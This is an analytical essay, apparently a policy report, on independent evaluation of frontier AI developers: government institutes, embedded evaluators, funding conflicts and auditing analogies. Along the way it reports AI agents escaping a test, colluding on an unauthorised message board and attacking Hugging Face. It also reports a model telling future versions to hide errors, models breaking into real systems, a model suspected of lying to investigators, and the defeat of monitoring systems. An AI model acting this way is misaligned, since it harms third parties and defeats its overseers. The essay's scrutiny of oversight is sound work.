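There is a decent case for keeping methods and particular flaws secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a power company would help attackers, and developers may share more information if they trust the government to keep it confidential. CAISI could still publish which models it tested, for how long and whether it had serious concerns. Under the guidance from Canada's industry ministry, discussed earlier, evaluators would describe in general terms whatever they withhold.

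Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through a private partner. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. This research is useful, but it does not include CAISI's findings from its own tests of unreleased models.

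The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work, and their contracts restrict their work for others, so they don't rely on money from developers. An extra assessor would make mistakes less likely, but readers still wouldn't see the results unless the government agreed to publish them.

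### Which conflicts remain

Public funding largely removes the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators. It is also harder for a developer to pick a lenient evaluator, because a company that wants its own government to test a model can't choose among competing institutes. But the developer can still refuse testing, or give the institute only a few days with a limited version of the model. An institute that wants early access to the next model therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as METR does.

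Staffing is a harder problem, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Collin Burns, who lost his job as CAISI director in April 2026, had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the post. According to Tom's Hardware, the administration pushed him out after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

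Burns had given up shares, which is the standard remedy for a financial conflict. But the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons. The public has no good way to tell whether the White House was protecting CAISI's independence or keeping out someone connected to a company it disliked, and that is a problem in itself.

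Governments also have their own reasons to want a particular result. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. CAISI's best-known unfavourable findings were about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, and publishing them fitted that aim, whereas reporting that an American company's flagship model was unsafe would not. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model a week before the president was due to praise its developer at a summit, officials would have a reason to delay the report even if no money from the developer was involved.

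That risk grew in late 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money.

AISI faces these pressures too. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This second role ties the institute's leadership more closely to policy. The October package that increased AISI's funding also included a promise of £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits. The credits don't pay for AISI's tests, but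 AISI works for British ministers, and ministers who want the credits have a reason to avoid a public argument with either company.

### Do public institutes report bad news more readily?

Nobody appears to have measured whether findings by public institutes are more likely to be published than findings by paid evaluators. A good study would give one of each the same model, access and time, then compare what they found with what eventually became public. Counting critical passages in published reports would not be enough, because it would miss findings that a developer or minister had suppressed.

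The individual cases are mixed. AISI's August report named two leading developers and described behaviour unflattering to both. But the harshest verdict on a model before release came from a private evaluator, Apollo, which advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR, also private but not paid by developers, has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The Audit Cards survey found that government institutes explained their terms no better than METR or Apollo did.

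My guess is that a public institute with secure funding and the freedom to publish would be somewhat more willing to report bad news than an evaluator who needs the developer's next contract. AISI in 2026 is the best example, although it is only one institute under one government. CAISI shows why the freedom to publish matters, because the US government was able to stop it from publishing findings about all developers' models, whereas a developer can usually suppress only findings about its own.

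## Evaluators working inside the developer

Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and employees. In an ordinary pre-release test, an evaluator gets the model, some documents and a deadline. An embedded team can also look at how the company trained the model, how its own staff use it and what has gone wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to take in such teams in autumn 2026, but on quite different terms.

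Embedding evaluators mainly reduces the developer's control over their access and time, and with the right contract it can also reduce control over publication. The developer still chooses the evaluators. They may also form closer personal ties with the people they have to judge, since they work alongside them for months.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

Until recently, developers brought in outside evaluators only after training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. But some worrying behaviour appears during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while GPT-5.6 Sol was being trained, it began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself. An outsider with access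 only to the finished model might never have seen this behaviour, especially if the model could recognise when it was being tested.

Training records also help an evaluator interpret a good result. For example, a model may always let people switch it off during a test, but if the developer trained it on very similar tests, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. John Steidley of Palisade Research has argued that outsiders can only find this out by seeing the training data and evaluation logs.

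Records of internal use are also valuable because they show what the model does on real tasks, such as fixing an engineer's code. A model that behaves well because a task looks like a test is less likely to behave well on real work.

Evaluators inside the company may also learn how it makes decisions. For example, they might find out that the safety team had asked for two more weeks of testing and that its managers had refused, while the public would learn only that the developer had released the model.

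Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that outsiders stationed inside OpenAI could have prevented its worst incident. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers may be right, because OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An evaluator reading training records would have had about two months to notice, but OpenAI's own staff had the same amount of time.

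### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

The biggest weakness is that Anthropic invited METR, and could respond to a harsh report by choosing a different evaluator or ending the programme. Regulators send examiners to a bank whether or not the bank wants them, and the bank cannot respond to a harsh report by switching to another regulator's examiners the next year.

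Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, makes another objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks METR's team of six is too small to audit a frontier developer. Large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with the developer's documents and to leave important things unread.

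Anthropic's records suggest he is right about the volume. When Anthropic searched for incidents in which its models had reached the internet during tests, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six people reading one transcript a minute, eight hours each working day, would need almost 13 years to read them all. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Embedded evaluators will have to rely on AI in the same way, or look at only a small sample.

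### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. Altman promised them "employee-like access".

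Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, which made the choice awkward. Anthropic's stated conditions for an evaluator include owning no shares in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic for income, so it could formally meet those conditions, but it would still have a reason to be lenient because a damning report on Claude would make Claude harder to sell. Keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from Accenture's consultants would help, although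 both would still work for the same parent company.

That month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation.

By early October, the negotiations had apparently moved far from the September promises. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Both companies disputed parts of these accounts.

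Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. For example, a developer that can redact whatever it considers confidential can keep an embarrassing finding out of a report without approving the full text.

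The developers' concern about leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator could carry what it learned at one company to a competitor. But the precautions under discussion would have drawbacks. One precaution was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would make it harder for anyone to speak to the evaluators in confidence. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but few organisations can do this work, and an evaluator limited to one host would depend on it far more.

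On 14 October METR published its own proposals. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### The two companies' terms

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

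SecureBio is in the lowest tier, which has the weakest right to publish. It is reviewing the chapter that disclosed the eleven-month filter gap, the one on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom afterwards.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of Anthropic's agreement with METR. The terms for OpenAI's assessors come mainly from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

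| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring still under discussion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
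| Access to employees | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from listed exceptions | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | None listed | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | None listed |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
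| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Yes, after redaction | Yes, but nothing about internal-only models | Will publish some findings |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It is also where a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.)

METR's team at Anthropic has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when they matter enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

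Under these terms, METR can publish its conclusions but may not be able to publish the evidence for them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified as long as it does not reveal what they covered. Redactions can remove a lot of evidence, as they did in METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

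Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad. Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

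The rule has a decent purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, publishing that refusal would at least make readers suspicious. But OpenAI may have withheld the logs that Apollo needs, and readers who learn only of the refusal can't tell whether the matter was trivial or serious.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than assessment. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for most of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. But a company that has recently discussed a sale of that size with the developer it is assessing has a potential conflict of interest, which Goodfire should address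 when it publishes its findings.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's critics say that these terms fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She added in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She wants assessors to interview employees because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

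The approved list works badly for those conversations. If an employee who is not on it approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An employee who wanted to report a problem that her manager had ignored would therefore have to let the company know first, and she might well decide not to report it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.) After choosing the organisation, a developer with this power can still favour friendly evaluators by rejecting individual critics.

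Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but wrote that it clearly did not meet Altman's commitment. The projects he could see were short pilots, and none checked whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. OpenAI itself had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also presented the programme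 as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

The critics are right about the promise, because an OpenAI employee can use Slack and speak to any colleague without asking permission, and no assessor can. But the programme is an improvement on most pre-release testing. METR will be able to examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest training run, and set its own priorities within that run. An evaluator with ten days of API access to the finished model can do none of this. The follow-up planned for Transluce would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which outsiders have almost never been able to see.

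### Three dismissals

At the start of October, during these negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that talking to METR had been his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Scripps News'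 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and praised the researchers' past work. It said it still intended to bring in outside assessors and was finalising their contracts. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported from unnamed sources that the three had allegedly shared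 confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and it may have good legal or personal reasons not to. The former employees have described their own conduct but can't prove that they didn't do something else.

Embedded evaluation suffers either way. An employee on OpenAI's approved list now knows that three colleagues who worked with outsiders on safety lost their jobs, but not exactly which conversation or document went too far, so the safest thing is to say as little as possible. The September letter had called for protection from retaliation before the three lost their jobs. A written list of what employees may not share, like the exceptions in Anthropic's agreement with METR, would also help, since staff could then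 speak freely about everything else. OpenAI says its policies were already clear, but Korbak's account suggests that at least one person who dealt with evaluators every day did not find them clear.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence on what outsiders can achieve inside a developer predates these agreements. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

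OpenAI planned for the team to spend two days on site. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, to fill gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The wider selection mattered because a search for signs of intrusion could miss agents that had helped in other ways.

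The investigators could also check how complete the new data was, which someone reading a company's summary of an incident cannot do. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Even so, six days was very little time for so much material. AI agents did much of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, and thought it had often sided with the agents it was reading about. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for the analysis. Even with independent investigators, an investigation is not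 fully independent if it depends on the developer's own model to analyse that model's misconduct.

OpenAI also limited what the team could investigate. They had agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they hid it. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour had developed in training. A researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions on the message board, but the team could not pursue this.

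The day before signing the agreement, METR had argued that investigators should look for such causes. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outsiders to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and it accepted that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI got a quick and informative account of what had happened, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI to explain why it had happened and whether it could happen again.

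OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main model involved had been trained and used. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had marked. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. Such changes can soften a report without removing any facts, and readers can't compare the drafts.

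### What Anthropic found while preparing for METR

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

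Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might eventually have found it anyway. But Anthropic evidently put the transcripts in order because it expected an outsider to read them, and doing so revealed the gap.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had said they were closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering account, but the first version shows why outsiders should see the transcripts as well as the company's interpretation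 of them.

METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents has much more generous terms than METR had at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees can share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

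METR says its staff also spent three weeks inside each company trying to defeat that company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found new weaknesses both times.

### How evaluators protect the relationship

Inside access gives evaluators more to lose if a developer stops cooperating. METR was unusually frank about this in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. Each company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

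None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. A company could therefore have left because it disliked its private report. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. If any did, their results were probably worse than those of the four that stayed.

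Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the rules and its own decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because customers and governments would want to know if one company is taking greater risks than the others.

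The Hugging Face investigators made a similar admission. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried that a harsh process would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Neither project involved any payment from the developers, so the pressure came from wanting the developers to cooperate again.

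## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Evaluators that depend on developers' fees have the same reason to stay on good terms with them as METR and Redwood did, and they also need the money to pay their staff. Someone other than the developer could pay the evaluator or choose it. Most proposals do both, but changing who chooses the evaluator probably matters more.

### Where evaluators get their money

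Some developers pay evaluators a fee. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, although it has said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Investors also fund the field. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its investors will eventually want revenue, and developers are obvious potential customers.

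Many developers also give evaluators free credits to use their models. The Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 worth. Credits are less tempting than cash because an evaluator can't spend them on salaries, but losing them could stop its work. METR uses its free credits for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt much more than one test.

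Philanthropy pays for most of the well-known nonprofits, and much of a nonprofit's money can come from a single funder. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists almost $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is about 95% of the donations listed with an amount.

Governments run their own institutes and also fund private evaluators. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and lists Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) among its donors. AISI wants METR to review the July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people. METR would then be reviewing one of its donors, which is the same kind of conflict that worries people when developers pay their evaluators. METR should disclose this conflict in the review, even if AISI's contribution is small.

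### METR's donors

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC found in METR's tax filing that its total contributions for 2024 were $13.6 million. Some coverage doubled the $71 million to get an annual budget, which is misleading because commitments can cover several years.

METR's rule against taking money from AI companies also covers donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This closes a loophole, since a developer's staff may own a lot of its shares.

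Critics say that developers' money can still reach METR through its donors. The most widely read version came from Kevin Bass, a Substack author. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported his allegations without verifying them. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the foundation Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. The stake may be as much as 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

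Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that they don't personally benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it does include pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and "many others", so readers can't trace all of the money.

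Even if Bass were right about the money, the incentive would be fairly weak. For example, if a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a foundation with $10 billion, including $2 billion in Anthropic shares, would lose $200 million, or 2% of its assets. It could still easily afford its grant to METR. A foundation with nearly all its money in Anthropic would have a much better reason to dislike the report.

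METR's staff have more direct ties to developers. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that the team also includes former Anthropic employees. One of them, Joe Benton, had just joined METR in September 2026, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Xataka also reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which several of METR's funders belong.

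Bak-Coleman (2026) argues more broadly against this arrangement in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organization. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

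Bak-Coleman is right that METR's good intentions don't answer this, because the test is what outsiders can reasonably believe. That doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, though. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in all five of its reviews, which a suspicious reader could take as leniency. But it also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed its account of an important threshold in November, which an organisation trying to protect Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to do.

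Donors could also push METR in the opposite direction. Many give because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and an evaluator that kept finding little to worry about might have more trouble raising another $71 million. Readers could judge both pressures better if METR published the size of each large donation, as Epoch does, and whether the donor has a substantial stake in a developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AEF-1 standard for letting donors' stakes stay undisclosed.

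### FrontierMath and late disclosure

In one well-known case, a developer had paid for the benchmark on which it announced a record score. Epoch launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper.

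In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

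There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. But readers who saw OpenAI's earlier score had no reason to ask about any of this, because they had heard of FrontierMath as an independent benchmark.

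Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its funders page lists OpenAI's support for developing FrontierMath and two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026. The page gives dollar amounts for most donations but none for this contract work, so readers cannot tell how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

### What one bad finding costs

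Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that before publishing an unfavourable report, an evaluator might ask itself, "Is my business going to dry up?" A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much money could be at stake.

Suppose an evaluator earns a fee F each year from one developer, which renews the contract with probability 0.95 after favourable findings but only 0.50 after one adverse finding. An evaluator that always reports favourably will keep the contract for an average of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 years and earn an average of 20F in fees.

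The evaluator can expect 0.95 × 20F = 19F from future contracts after favourable findings and 0.50 × 20F = 10F after an adverse finding, assuming that it goes back to favourable findings if the developer renews. An adverse finding therefore costs the evaluator 9F, or $4.5 million if the fee is $500,000.

This probably overstates the cost. Money in twenty years is worth less than money now, and at an interest rate of 5% the cost falls to 4.5F. The fee also has to cover the evaluator's expenses, so the lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue. But a small nonprofit that loses a contract may have to lay people off, and lower expenses would do little to make up for that.

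Renewal also changes the mix of evaluators. An evaluator that reports something adverse every year keeps its contract for only two years on average. If 100 strict evaluators and 100 lenient ones start with contracts, about 3 strict and 77 lenient ones will still have them after five renewals. Developers would then work almost entirely with lenient evaluators, even though no evaluator had changed a finding to please them.

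Suppose a third party draws the evaluator at random each year and pays it a fixed fee. The evaluator then has the same probability p of getting next year's contract whatever it reports. If that contract is worth V, the evaluator's expected income from it is pV whether the finding is favourable or adverse, so an adverse finding costs it no expected income.

Changing only who pays the fee would not have this effect. If a charity paid but the developer still decided on renewal, the adverse finding would still cost the evaluator 9F. The cost would be zero if the developer had to pay a fixed fee to whichever evaluator the third party drew. Similarly, METR charges no fee but still stands to lose whatever a year of access is worth to it if developers can decide not to invite it back.

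But random assignment also removes the reward for good work. An evaluator that merely copied the developer's results would be as likely to get a contract next year as one that found a serious flaw, so somebody has to check the evaluators' work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must submit environmental audits each year. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, picked at random, moved to a new system, and the others stayed under the usual one.

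The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical teams repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants (back-checks). In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The back-checks suggested that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were picking numbers that let the plant pass.

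Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had polluted the most.

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the plants got all three together. It therefore doesn't prove that random assignment works on its own. The back-checks gave auditors a good reason to measure properly, because they knew someone might repeat their measurements.

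### Bond ratings and financial audits

Bond ratings provide cleaner evidence on the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers.

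While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had the most to gain from a generous rating, because the expected fees were high or the bond's quality was poor. The study doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, so S&P may have been too harsh before. But there is no obvious reason why better methods would have raised ratings only for those bonds. Issuers also chose whether to do business with an agency, so the switch probably changed who chose the agency as well as who paid it.

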